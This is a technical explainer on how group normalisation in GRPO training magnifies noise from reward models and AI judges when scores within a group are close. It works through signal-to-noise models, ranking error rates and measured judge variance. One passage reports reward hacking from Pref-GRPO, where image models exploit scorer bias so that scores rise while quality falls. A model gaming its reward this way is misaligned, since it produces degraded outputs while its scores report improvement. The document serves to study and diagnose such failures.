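# How group normalisation magnifies reward noise when scores are close together

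## How a group of scores becomes a training signal

Group normalisation is a step in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a language or image model produces outputs, receives scores for them, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. Developers have the model respond to one prompt several times and score every response. They then subtract the group's average from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response. The step spread with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) fits ten recent methods related to GRPO into one general formula, though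 not all ten divide by the standard deviation.

When the scores in a group are close together, that division magnifies the small differences between them. Some or all of those differences may reflect scoring error rather than response quality.

### One round of training

A round begins with a batch of prompts, such as mathematics questions or requests for a short story. For each prompt, the model samples a group of G responses. The responses differ because the model picks each token (a word or a fragment of one) at random according to its current probabilities. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives 8 or 16 as the usual choice, which developers tend to make by convention rather than calculation.

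Each response then receives a score. In mathematics and programming, the scorer can be a program that compares the final answer with the correct one or runs a set of tests. Where no such check exists, developers use a reward model or an AI judge. A reward model is a separate network, usually trained on pairs of responses to the same question, that outputs a number as a proxy for human preference. An AI judge is a general language model instructed to score or compare responses. Shao and colleagues used a reward model even though they were working on mathematics, so GRPO used finely graded scores from the start.

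The training program computes G advantages from the G scores, then uses them to update the model's parameters. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the response, a negative one lowers it, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly. In the basic version, every token in a response gets the same advantage. The next round uses new responses sampled from the updated model.

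Two other parts of the method limit how much training can change the model. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio, and an optional penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself. Neither is used to calculate the advantage. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for an open-source implementation, the penalty is off by default and leaving it out is common practice.

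### From scores to advantages

Write r_i for the score of response i, and take the mean and the standard deviation (std) over the scores of its group. The advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (std + ε)

where ε is a very small positive constant. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* has no ε, but implementations normally add one. Apart from that detail the formula has lasted: *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives the same subtraction and the same division.

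The subtraction step is less controversial than the division. Suppose three responses score 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. All three scores are positive, so an update proportional to the raw scores would make every response more likely, including the worst. Over many rounds the better responses would still gain, because their updates are larger, but any single update would be erratic. The standard fix is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected score for the prompt, so that only responses scoring above it become more likely.

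Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method from which GRPO derives, gets its baseline from a value network that learns to predict scores and is typically about as large as the model being trained. Shao and colleagues dropped this network to save memory and computation, and used the group's average score instead. This does little harm, because subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the response reduces the variance of the update without changing its expected direction. The group mean does depend slightly on the response, since it includes the response's own score, but Bay and Yearick show that this only introduces a constant factor, as r_i − mean equals (G − 1)/G times the difference between r_i and the average score of the *other* responses. The learning rate, which sets the overall step size, absorbs this factor.

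Subtracting the group's mean from each score r_i gives the mean-only advantage, r_i − mean. This advantage is still in the units of the score, so a response 0.05 above average gets a tenth of the weight in the update that a response 0.5 above average gets.

GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantage measures how many standard deviations a response's score lies above or below the group's average. This keeps updates comparable when prompts or scorers differ in scale. The population version of the standard deviation divides the sum of squared distances from the mean by G before taking the square root, while the sample version divides by G − 1 and is slightly larger. Bay and Yearick use the population version, as does *Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct* (2025), while the code behind *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026)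 used the sample version. Using the sample version instead of the population version multiplies every advantage by the square root of (G − 1)/G, which is 0.82 for three responses and 0.99 for 64. This doesn't affect how groups of the same size compare with each other.

The constant ε prevents division by zero when all responses in a group score the same. In that case both the numerator and the standard deviation are zero, so with ε the advantages are zero and the group has no effect on the update. The documentation of another training library, ModelScope's *trinity.algorithm.advantage_fn.grpo_advantage module*, gives this as the purpose of the constant and sets it to 10⁻⁶. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 10⁻⁴.

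At these values, ε does little to protect against close scores. It halves the advantages only when the standard deviation is as small as ε. Scores of 0.4999, 0.5 and 0.5001 still produce advantages of about ±1.21 for the outer two responses if ε is 10⁻⁶, and ±0.55 if it is 10⁻⁴. For gaps of 0.05, neither value of ε changes the advantages at two decimal places.

### What the division removes

Adding the same number b to every score in a group raises the mean by b and leaves each score's distance from the mean unchanged, so the advantages don't change. Multiplying every score by a positive number a multiplies both the distances and the standard deviation by a. This factor cancels in the division, so the advantages again stay the same, except that ε acts as if it were ε/a.

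*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a correction that this invariance cancels. If a checking program makes mistakes at known rates, one can correct its verdicts by subtracting one constant from each and dividing by another. Normalising the corrected verdicts within the group undoes both operations, so the correction has no effect on training. The paper's corrected methods therefore avoid this kind of normalisation.

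The second property is that the squared advantages in a group add up to G, whatever the scores are, provided that they are not all equal and ε is ignored. Each squared advantage is a score's squared distance from the mean divided by the squared standard deviation. By definition, the squared distances add up to G times the squared population standard deviation, so the division leaves G. With the sample standard deviation the total is G − 1, which is the form Li and colleagues state.

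An example from Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, makes both properties visible. One group of three responses has scores 0, 0.5 and 1, and another has 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Assume for now that the scores contain no error at all. With the population standard deviation:

| Scores | Mean-only advantages | Standard deviation | Advantages after division | Total squared advantage |
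|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | −0.5, 0, +0.5 | 0.408 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 | 3 |
| 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 | −0.05, 0, +0.05 | 0.041 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 | 3 |

The second set of scores is the first divided by ten and shifted, so the normalised advantages are identical. If we only subtract the mean, the advantages differ by a factor of ten and their sums of squares by a factor of a hundred (0.5 against 0.005). Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, so the advantages no longer show whether a group had one excellent and one worthless response or three nearly equal ones.

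The effect on training depends on how the update uses the total squared advantage. Each response contributes its gradient, the direction of parameter change that would make it more likely, multiplied by its advantage. If the gradients within a group have equal length and point in unrelated directions, the squared length of their weighted sum is proportional to the total squared advantage, so every group whose scores are not all identical produces an equally large update. Real responses to one prompt share wording and ideas, so the updates are only roughly equal in size. For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick derive the exact update, which is the standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average gradient of the right responses and that of the wrong ones.

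The usual optimizer, AdamW, which converts gradients into parameter changes, does not restore the scale lost in normalisation. It divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Fontana and colleagues prove that multiplying all the scores in a run by one constant then leaves training essentially unchanged, as long as the penalty for moving away from the reference copy is off and a small stabilising constant inside the optimizer is negligible. Under those conditions the overall scale of the scores hardly matters, but the scale of one group relative to another can still matter, and group normalisation discards that information.

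### Right-or-wrong rewards and graded scores

With rewards of 0 and 1 the loss is modest, because such groups cannot come arbitrarily close to a tie. If k of G responses are correct, the population standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. In a group of eight, the standard deviation has only four possible values other than zero, from 0.33 when a single response is right or wrong to 0.5 for an even split. The value for a seven-to-one split is therefore about two thirds of the maximum, although *What Broke & Why* calls it tiny. Li and colleagues calculate that, for groups of eight, dividing by the standard deviation can favour one mixed group over another by a factor of at most 1.51. If all eight responses receive the same reward, the advantages are zero.

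The standard deviation of graded scores has no such floor. It can be small whenever the scorer's scale has fine steps and the responses land near one another on it, even if they are not nearly equal in any absolute sense. A reward model outputs a number with many decimal places, so two different responses rarely tie exactly. AI judges often score in small steps. In the scheme of Weng and colleagues, a language model marks each item on a list of weighted criteria written for the prompt as met (1), partly met (0.5) or unmet (0), and the weighted average is one component of the score. On a list of ten equally weighted criteria, changing a single mark from "partly met" to "met" moves that average by 0.05, which is the whole gap between neighbouring responses in the narrow group above.

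Li and colleagues give a more extreme case. They train a model to recommend films, books and music from online threads in which several people have answered the same request. One way to score a suggested title is by the share of those people who named it. Suppose 40 people replied and the model samples eight lists. At some position, one list has a title that a single person named, and the other seven have titles that nobody named. The scores at that position are 0.025 and seven zeros. With the sample standard deviation, the advantages are +2.47 for the one list and −0.35 for each of the others, the same as if all 40 people had named the title. Li and colleagues call this a worst case, not the typical one, but it follows directly from the formula. It cannot happen with 0/1 rewards, because two unequal scores always differ by 1.

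The division also makes the change from a tie to a near-tie abrupt. Three responses with identical scores have no effect on the model. If two of those scores move apart by a hundredth of a point, the group's squared advantages add up to at least 95% of their full total, with ε at either 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁴.

Magnifying small differences is not necessarily a fault if they are real, and a developer may be content for the model to learn from them at full strength. But scores from reward models and AI judges contain a random part. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats the score as the true usefulness of the response plus noise with variance τ². Weng and colleagues took 100 prompts with 16 fixed responses each and had their AI judge score every group ten times. Without exact checking programs, the advantage of a response changed sign between scorings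 18.6% of the time. In the narrow group, a second scoring that swapped the 0.45 and the 0.55 would swap the advantages too, so the response that had received −1.22 would now receive +1.22. If the differences of 0.05 are noise of this kind, the model is learning from random variation in the scoring rather than from differences in quality.

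## How often noise puts close responses in the wrong order

A reward model or AI judge can give a worse response a higher score than a better one. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by a positive number both preserve the order of the responses, so the mean-only and normalised advantages have the same ranking errors. The division only changes how much weight those errors carry in the update. How often they occur depends on the size of the true differences in quality relative to the scoring noise.

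### A model of noisy scores

The usual way to describe this is to split each score into two parts:

r_i = f_i + e_i

Here f_i is the true quality of response i, and e_i is the scoring noise, a random error with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The errors of different responses are independent. The model leaves out scoring bias, which does not average to zero. If a judge consistently favours long responses, for example, the formulas below do not count the mistakes this causes.

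The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the two parts:

SNR = (variance of f within the group) / τ²

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the ratio this way for groups that an AI judge scores. At an SNR of 1, quality and noise vary equally. The ratio depends on the group as well as the judge, because the same judge may easily tell an excellent response from a useless one but fail to tell two good ones apart.

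Suppose the numbers in the previous section's two groups of three are now true qualities, and the scorer's noise has τ = 0.05. The wide group (0, 0.5 and 1) has a variance of 0.167 and an SNR of about 67. The narrow group (0.45, 0.5 and 0.55) has a variance of 0.0017 and an SNR of about 0.67, a hundred times lower with the same scorer.

### Three error rates

Take two responses whose true qualities differ by d. Their scores differ by d plus the difference between two independent errors. The variances of independent errors add up, so that difference has variance 2τ² and standard deviation τ√2. The scores come out in the wrong order when the errors favour the worse response by more than d. If the noise is Gaussian, the probability of this is

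Φ(−d / (τ√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With τ = 0.05, the error rate is 44% for a gap of 0.01, 24% for 0.05, 8% for 0.1 and 0.2% for 0.2. Ordering two responses 0.01 apart is therefore little better than tossing a coin, while a gap of four times the noise is almost safe.

In the narrow group, noise puts each neighbouring pair in the wrong order 24% of the time and the outer pair 8% of the time. All three responses come out in the right order in 54% of scorings. In the wide group, the chance that noise reverses a given neighbouring pair is below one in a trillion.

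Developers do not know the true gaps, so an average over many possible gaps is more useful. Suppose that quality also follows a Gaussian distribution across the responses the model might produce, and pick two of them at random. Their gap in quality and their gap in noise are then independent Gaussian variables. Divide each by its own standard deviation and plot one against the other. The resulting cloud of points looks the same in every direction, so the share of points inside any wedge is the wedge's angle as a fraction of the full circle. The pairs with the wrong order fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arctan(1/√SNR). Their share of all pairs is

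arctan(1/√SNR) / π

This gives a 43% chance of putting a pair in the wrong order at an SNR of 0.05, 25% at 1 and 7% at 20. With τ = 0.05, the standard deviations of true quality at those ratios are 0.011, 0.05 and 0.22. A group of eight responses contains 28 pairs, so on average about 12, 7 and 2 of them are in the wrong order, compared with 14 if the scores were pure noise.

The error rate falls slowly at high signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) because even a group whose responses vary widely in quality contains a few pairs that nearly tie. Halving the error rate from 7% to 3.5% requires raising the SNR from about 20 to about 80.

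Training compares each response with the group's mean, however, and not with one other response, so it also matters how often the advantage has the correct sign. Zheng and colleagues derive this for a response whose true quality is one standard deviation from the group's mean. The observed mean contains the average of all the errors, including 1/G of the response's own error. After subtraction, the remaining error has variance τ²(1 − 1/G). The sign is correct unless that error points the wrong way and exceeds the true distance from the mean, which gives a probability of

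Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G))

For groups of eight, this is about 59% at an SNR of 0.05 and 86% at an SNR of 1. Sampling more responses does not help. At an SNR of 1, the figure falls towards 84% as the group grows, because the group mean then cancels less of the response's own error.

These figures are too high for most responses, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. In a Gaussian group, about two thirds of responses lie within one standard deviation of the mean. For a response half a standard deviation away, the probability of a correct sign at an SNR of 1 drops from 86% to 70%. Averaged over the whole group, the chance of a wrong sign equals the chance that a random pair is in the wrong order, because subtracting the mean reduces the variances of quality and noise by the same factor.

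| SNR | Random pair in the wrong order | Correct sign, one standard deviation from the mean (G = 8) | Correct sign, average over all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 43% | 59% | 57% |
| 1 | 25% | 86% | 75% |
| 20 | 7% | over 99.9% | 93% |

Zheng and colleagues also point out that real scoring errors are not Gaussian and include consistent biases, for instance towards longer responses. They add that errors are correlated across responses to the same prompt, and say this lowers the effective SNR. But if a judge scores every response in a group too high by the same amount, subtracting the mean removes the error, and the effective SNR goes up. Errors shared by only part of a group are more harmful. When every response in a certain style gets the same undeserved bonus, the errors push the model towards that style instead of partly cancelling.

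### How much scores move when only the wording changes

Measuring τ requires scoring the same content more than once. Zheng and colleagues did this with travel plans for two, three, five or eight people whose wishes conflict. They took five real queries, expanded each to all four party sizes, and prepared a low-, a medium- and a high-quality plan for every combination, 60 plans in all. They produced 55 rewordings of each plan, five in each of eleven families. Some families changed the order in which the plan discusses the travellers, or moved the passage about a traveller who gets a poor deal. Others changed only headings or bullet points. The researchers made some of the changes with simple rules and the rest with a language model, working from a structured record of the plan's facts so that the content stayed the same.

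Three AI judges (Qwen3.5-Plus, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) scored every version from 1 to 10. They also scored each original five times without any change. All three ran at temperature zero, a setting at which the model always picks its most probable next token. For the medium- and high-quality plans, the variances averaged over the three judges were:

| Travellers | Variance over exact repeats | Variance over rewordings | Standard deviation over rewordings, on a 0–1 scale |
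|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 1.28 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 1.10 | 0.12 |

The last column rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, which makes the noise about twice the τ = 0.05 of the examples above. With eight travellers and Gaussian noise, two plans with a true gap of 0.05 would come out in the wrong order 38% of the time, compared with 24% at τ = 0.05.

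Scoring the same text again shows only part of this noise. Gemini gave identical text the same score every time, but its scores for reworded versions had a variance of up to 1.72. For one plan with three travellers, changing only which traveller came first moved Gemini's score from 3.5 to 5.5, and DeepSeek's scores for five different orders ranged from 3.5 to 8.3. Averaging repeated scores of the same response would remove none of Gemini's variation.

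Some of that variation may be scoring bias rather than noise. If a judge always prefers plans that start with the hardest traveller to please, the model can learn to write them that way. The variances do not distinguish bias from noise, but they depend on the kind of rewording. With eight travellers, reordering explanations from cause-to-effect to effect-to-cause gave a variance of 0.93 across all three judges and all quality levels. Changing only spacing, bullets and emphasis gave 0.52, and exact repeats gave 0.34.

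Zheng and colleagues stress that the noise grows with the number of travellers. For medium- and high-quality plans, the variance across rewordings was 1.87 times as high with eight travellers as with two. The evidence for this trend is weaker than the evidence for the noise itself, because each combination of quality and party size rests on only five queries, the variance was higher with five travellers than with eight, and it fell for Qwen's scores of medium-quality plans. For low-quality plans, the variance fell by more than two thirds, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to scores clustering near the bottom of the scale.

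Asking the judge for a more structured assessment had mixed effects in tests with Gemini on the medium- and high-quality plans. For eight travellers, a single overall score had a variance across rewordings of 1.57, and scoring five fixed dimensions of quality lowered it to 0.82. A checklist of yes-or-no questions raised it to 2.22, since each answer that flips moves the total by a whole item. For two travellers, the single overall score was the most stable, with a variance of 0.45.

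Some of the variation comes from how the judge balances the travellers against each other. To measure this, Zheng and colleagues had Gemini give each traveller a weight and a satisfaction score, and computed the total as the weighted sum. The weights should stay the same across rewordings of a plan, because they all answer the same request, but they changed. In one plan for five people, weight shifted from three travellers with satisfaction scores of 8, 8 and 6 to two with scores of 1 and 2, which lowered the total by 0.69 points.

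Drift of this kind does no harm if everyone is equally satisfied, because the weights always add up to 1. Otherwise its effect grows with the differences in satisfaction. If the weight of each of n travellers drifts with the same variance and the weights are equally correlated, the drift adds the following amount to the variance of the total:

n²/(n − 1) × (variance of the drift) × (variance of satisfaction across travellers)

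The table below lists the measured shifts in the total score. The first three columns give them as a percentage of that score's standard deviation.

| Travellers | Average shift | 95th percentile | Full range | Share of score variance due to drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 27.9% | 51.4% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 61.4% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 14.4% | 37.9% | 81.2% | 5.3% |

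Zheng and colleagues conclude from these numbers that drift alone can flip the sign of an advantage when two responses score within one standard deviation of each other. The table does not establish this, because its standard deviation is the spread over rewordings of one plan, whereas GRPO compares different plans, whose scores may be further apart or closer together. The last column shows that drift accounts for at most 7.4% of the variance, so nearly all the noise comes from the satisfaction scores themselves.

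They also work out what would happen if drift were the main source of noise and did not shrink as the party grew. The SNR would fall in proportion to 1/n, and the chance of a correct sign would fall towards 50%. In fact, the measured drift roughly halved in absolute terms between two and eight travellers. It rose from 5% to 11% of a weight, but the average weight fell from one half to one eighth.

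As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues set the weights from the request alone, before scoring any plan, and assess each traveller separately. Recomputing the totals with fixed weights lowered the variance across rewordings from 0.96 to 0.75 for eight travellers but left it at 0.88 for five. They then trained a model with GRPO on 6,000 travel queries. On a separate benchmark, it scored 7.07 with their reward for how well its plans served the whole party, compared with 6.50 when the reward was a single overall score and 6.17 before GRPO.

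That gain cannot be attributed to lower noise alone, because the new reward also checked facts with software tools and gave more weight to travellers who are hard to satisfy. The reward based on five fixed dimensions was much more stable under rewording than the single overall score when parties were large, but it led to a worse result than that score (6.31).

### Noise compared with the spread inside a group

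The travel-plan experiment measured the noise, but not how much true quality varies among the responses a model samples for one prompt, so its variances are not enough to calculate an SNR.

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the spread of scores within a group with the scoring noise for one example query. They were training agents to plan trips and write research reports, where a response is a whole trajectory of reasoning, tool use and a final answer. They measured the spread between trajectories from a single round of scoring, and the noise by scoring each trajectory repeatedly. The spread and the noise were similar in size.

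This implies an SNR well below 1, because the variance of scores from a single round is, on average, the variance of true quality plus the noise variance τ². If the noise has a standard deviation 90% as large as the observed spread, it makes up 81% of the variance. The SNR is then 0.23, and 36% of random pairs come out in the wrong order. If the noise is as large as the observed spread, the scores contain no detectable difference in quality. However, Zhang and colleagues chose this one query to illustrate the problem, so it cannot show how common such groups are.

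The rescoring by Weng and colleagues covers 100 prompts. If their 18.6% rate of sign changes is the chance that two independent scorings disagree, and quality and noise are both Gaussian, then the SNR is about 5 and 13% of pairs are in the wrong order. That is much better than the *ArenaRL* example, but it is an average over prompts, which can include both clear-cut groups and near-ties. It also leaves out the noise that only rewording would reveal.

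Another check is to compare the rankings of two judges. In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) train agents that search the web and write reports. They ranked three responses to each of 45 open-ended tasks with two judges, the small Qwen3-4B model that they had used in training and the larger GPT-OSS-20B. The rankings were identical for 28 tasks. The judges disagreed about one pair in 12 tasks and two pairs in 5, and no ranking was completely reversed. In total, they disagreed on 22 of 135 pairs, or 16%. Xie and colleagues inspected the disagreements by hand and found them concentrated on responses with close scores, as the model of independent noise predicts.

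The disagreement rate between two judges doesn't directly give their error rate, because both judges can be wrong about a pair even when they agree. If each judge made mistakes independently and at the same rate, a disagreement rate of 16% would mean that each was wrong about 9% of the time. Any preference the judges share would add errors that this comparison cannot detect.

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) ranked 25 customer-service agents by the average score an AI judge gave their conversations with simulated customers, and again by how often they completed the task. Mostly automatic checks, which did not depend on a judge's opinion, determined whether the task was completed. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94 over all 25 agents. Among the top 11, it fell to between 0.25 and 0.51, depending on the judge, and none of these values was statistically significant. When two agents'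 success rates differed by less than 0.1, the main judge preferred the less successful one in 31% of pairs. When the rates differed widely, it did so in under 1%.

A drop like this can occur even if the judge is no worse at assessing good agents. Correlation depends on the SNR, and selecting only the top of the range reduces the variance of quality while the noise stays the same. In the Gaussian model, shrinking the spread of quality to a fifth of its original size would by itself lower a correlation of 0.94 to about 0.48.

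*GAUGE* compares whole agents, not responses to one prompt, so its figures do not apply directly to GRPO. Each agent's score is an average over roughly 150 conversations, which removes much of the random noise. A judge that compares single responses would probably make more mistakes at the same score gap.

The 31% is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 50%. The measured success rates contain sampling error too, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be errors in those rates. That could also help explain why averaging four judges did not reduce the error rate. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the judges getting the same pairs wrong. If they are right, part of the error is not independent noise, and adding more judges of the same kind will not remove it.

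### Why scores bunch together

Scores can be close because the responses really are similar, or because the scorer fails to spread them out.

Training tends to make responses more alike. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang and colleagues report that an agent's trajectories become more similar as it improves, until their scores fall into a narrow range such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. The variance of true quality then shrinks, but the noise does not. They suggest the noise may even grow, because a judge is more easily swayed by length or chance when real differences are small. If trajectories do converge this way, near-ties become more common as training succeeds. Their rescoring of one query covers only a single point in training, so it does not test this.

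Judges may also use only a small part of the scale. Xie and colleagues first had their judge mark each criterion for a report as met, partly met or unmet, without showing it any other report. In roughly half of the cases, the total was about 1, the maximum. They suspect that a judge tends to give generous scores when it has no other report for comparison.

In their next attempt, the judge decided whether each report was better than, equal to or worse than one by a stronger model. This also failed because the agent's reports lost almost every time in early training, so nearly all scores were zero. In the final version, the judge sees both reports and rates each from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The score is the agent's share of the two reports' combined total.

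Criteria that are too easy have the same effect as a generous judge. Once most responses satisfy every item, there is no room left on the scale to score the better ones higher.

A narrow score range does not cause ranking errors by itself. If a judge compresses the true differences and the noise by the same factor, the SNR and all three error rates stay the same. A judge that gave only scores between 0.8 and 0.9 could still rank responses well if its noise were around 0.001. The SNR falls when the scale compresses differences in quality more than noise. Easy criteria can do this because two responses of different quality can both satisfy every item, while a single misjudged item still separates their scores.

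Coarse scales turn some near-ties into exact ties. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measure this with a tie rate, the average share of response pairs in a group that receive identical rewards. A group of eight with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0 has 15 tied pairs out of 28, a tie rate of 54%. The researchers trained small models on medical and scientific questions, using judgments that either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. The ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight settings compared, and in seven they also lowered the share of groups in which every response got the same reward.

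Breaking a tie helps only if the new order is right more often than not. Two tied responses get equal advantages, but a judge that separates them at random will favour the worse one half the time. Evidence on whether finer ratings improve the order is mixed. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings matched the labels of three stronger models less often than true-or-false verdicts did in all four settings. But across both judges, repeated ratings agreed with each other more often than repeated verdicts did in seven of eight settings.

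The models trained on ratings had the higher average test score in 10 of 16 comparisons, including 7 of the 8 that used GPT-OSS-20B. So some of the finer distinctions probably reflected real quality, although several of the score differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

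## What dividing by the spread does to a ranking error

Noise mostly misranks responses that are nearly equal in quality. When advantages are computed by subtracting only the mean, a group of such responses has little effect on the model because its scores are all close to the mean. Also dividing by the standard deviation gives the group as much weight as any other, so its ranking errors have a larger effect on the model.

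### The same errors in two groups

A constructed example shows the size of the effect. In a near-tie group, the differences in true quality are small compared with the scoring noise. Take one with true qualities of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, and compare it with a spread group whose qualities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The scorer makes the same four errors in both groups: +0.05, −0.02, +0.01 and −0.04. Errors of this size are ordinary for τ = 0.05. With the population standard deviation, the advantages are:

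| Group | True quality | Noise | Score | Mean-only advantage | Normalised advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.85 | +0.035 | +1.35 |
| Near-tie | 0.81 | −0.02 | 0.79 | −0.025 | −0.96 |
| Near-tie | 0.82 | +0.01 | 0.83 | +0.015 | +0.58 |
| Near-tie | 0.83 | −0.04 | 0.79 | −0.025 | −0.96 |
| Spread | 0.2 | +0.05 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1.26 |
| Spread | 0.4 | −0.02 | 0.38 | −0.12 | −0.61 |
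| Spread | 0.6 | +0.01 | 0.61 | +0.11 | +0.56 |
| Spread | 0.8 | −0.04 | 0.76 | +0.26 | +1.31 |

The scores keep the correct order in the spread group, but in the near-tie group four of the six pairs are in the wrong order and a fifth is tied. Training then pushes the worst response in the near-tie group up the most (+1.35) and pushes the best one down (−0.96). Without noise, the normalised advantages in both groups would have been −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34.

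With Gaussian noise and τ = 0.05, the worst of the four near-tie responses gets the highest score in about 16% of scorings.

The mean-only advantages favour the worst response too, so the division did not cause the error. But the near-tie group's scores have a standard deviation of 0.026, compared with 0.198 in the spread group, so its mean-only advantages are about 7.6 times smaller overall. The division removes this difference in size, and the squared advantages then add up to 4 in both groups.

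If training changed only the probabilities of these four responses, the mistake would do little harm, because the best and worst differ by just 0.03. We can estimate the direct effect on average quality by multiplying each normalised advantage by the response's true distance from the group's mean quality and summing the products. The sum is −0.027 for the near-tie group and +0.89 for the spread group. However, the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a full-sized update from the near-tie group also changes its responses to other prompts, in a direction that has little to do with quality.

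### How much of an advantage is noise

Each normalised advantage has a part that comes from quality and a part that comes from noise:

A_i = (f_i − f̄)/σ + (e_i − ē)/σ

Here f̄ and ē are the group's average quality and average error, and σ is the standard deviation of its scores. Quality and noise are independent, so over many scorings the observed variance σ² averages about Var(f) + τ². Dividing by σ rescales this total to 1 in every group. The share that comes from noise is

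τ² / (Var(f) + τ²) = 1 / (1 + SNR)

The near-tie group has an SNR of 0.05 and the spread group an SNR of 20, so noise makes up about 95% of the near-tie group's variance and 5% of the spread group's. The rescoring experiment of Weng and colleagues implies an SNR of about 5, which would give a noise share of 17%. The single *ArenaRL* query has an SNR of 0.23, which would give a noise share of 81%.

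The formula slightly overstates the shares for small groups, because subtracting the group's mean removes part of the noise. With four responses, it removes a quarter of the noise variance on average, which lowers the shares from 95% and 5% to 94% and 4%.

Before the division, the noise has the same variance in both groups, τ² = 0.0025. The division multiplies that variance by about 380 in the near-tie group and about 19 in the spread group. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* gives this amplification of noise in finely graded rewards as its reason for omitting the division.

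### The factor 1/σ in the gradient

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, follow the division through to the parameter update. They train image models with reward models that score each image separately. If one leaves out clipping and the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and treats σ as a constant for the group, the gradient is

(1/σ) × the average over responses of (r_i − mean) × (the gradient of response i's probability ratio)

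The probability ratio compares how likely the response is under the updated model and under the model that produced it. The factor 1/σ in the expression comes from the division. In the constructed example, it is about 38 for the near-tie group and 5 for the spread group.

Reward models often give similar images nearly equal scores, and dividing by the spread of those scores turns negligible gaps into large advantages. Wang, Li and colleagues call this effect an "illusory advantage".

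The length of the gradient would be proportional to 1/σ, as they conclude, only if the distances from the mean stayed the same while σ changed. But σ depends on those distances. If all the scores in a group move closer together, the distances shrink at the same rate as σ, so the normalised advantages do not grow. The near-tie group therefore gets about as large an update as the spread group, and its update does not grow without limit as its scores converge.

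The derivation also places 1/σ outside an average over prompts, which is valid only if every prompt has the same σ. In that case, multiplying by 1/σ would be the same as changing the learning rate. It distorts training only because σ varies from prompt to prompt.

"Illusory advantage" covers scoring bias as well as noise. *Pref-GRPO* uses the term to explain a form of reward hacking in which scores keep rising while the images get worse. One reward model led to oversaturated images, and another to unnaturally dark ones. Independent random errors would not consistently favour dark images, so these failures point to a bias in the scorer. Dividing by the spread magnifies a small bias just as it does a small random error. *Pref-GRPO* proposes comparing images in pairs and using each image's win rate as its score.

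### A lower bound on the error of an update

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, derive a limit on how accurate a normalised update can be. An update from K sampled responses is an estimate of the average update that the prompt would produce over all possible responses and scoring errors. Their Proposition N.1 states that the mean squared error of this estimate is at least

(1/K) × (τ² / RV) × (the average squared length of a response's gradient)

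where RV, the reward variance, is the total variance of the scores for the prompt.

The proof assumes that each score is a true value plus an error. The error must average zero for every response and have the same variance for all responses to the prompt, but it need not be Gaussian. The K responses must be independent. The proposition uses the prompt's true mean and standard deviation, whereas GRPO estimates both from the group, so the result is only approximate for small groups.

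The error in a response's score multiplies that response's gradient. These products average to zero, so they add variance to the update without changing its expected value. Dividing by the standard deviation turns an error variance of τ² into τ²/RV, and averaging over K responses divides its contribution to the update's variance by K.

For a fixed amount of noise, the bound grows in proportion to 1/RV as the scores move closer together. But RV includes the noise, so it cannot fall below τ², and the ratio τ²/RV cannot exceed 1. This ratio equals 1/(1 + SNR), the noise share from above. If the gradients in the two groups have similar lengths, the bound is 20 times higher for the near-tie group than for the spread group. With mean-only advantages, the same reasoning gives a minimum error of τ²/K times the average squared gradient length, which is equal for the two groups.

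Dividing by the spread multiplies the expected update and its error by the same factor, so the ratio of the update to its error stays the same. *RAGEN-2* gives an upper bound of √(K × RV)/τ on this ratio, but the bound is too loose for near-ties. If all responses are equally good, RV equals τ² and the bound is √K, although the expected update is zero.

Noise contributes nothing to the expected update, so replacing RV with the variance of true quality gives a tighter bound, √(K × SNR). For groups of four, this bound is 0.45 in the near-tie case and 8.9 in the spread case, with or without the division. The typical random error in the near-tie group is therefore at least twice as long as the expected update.

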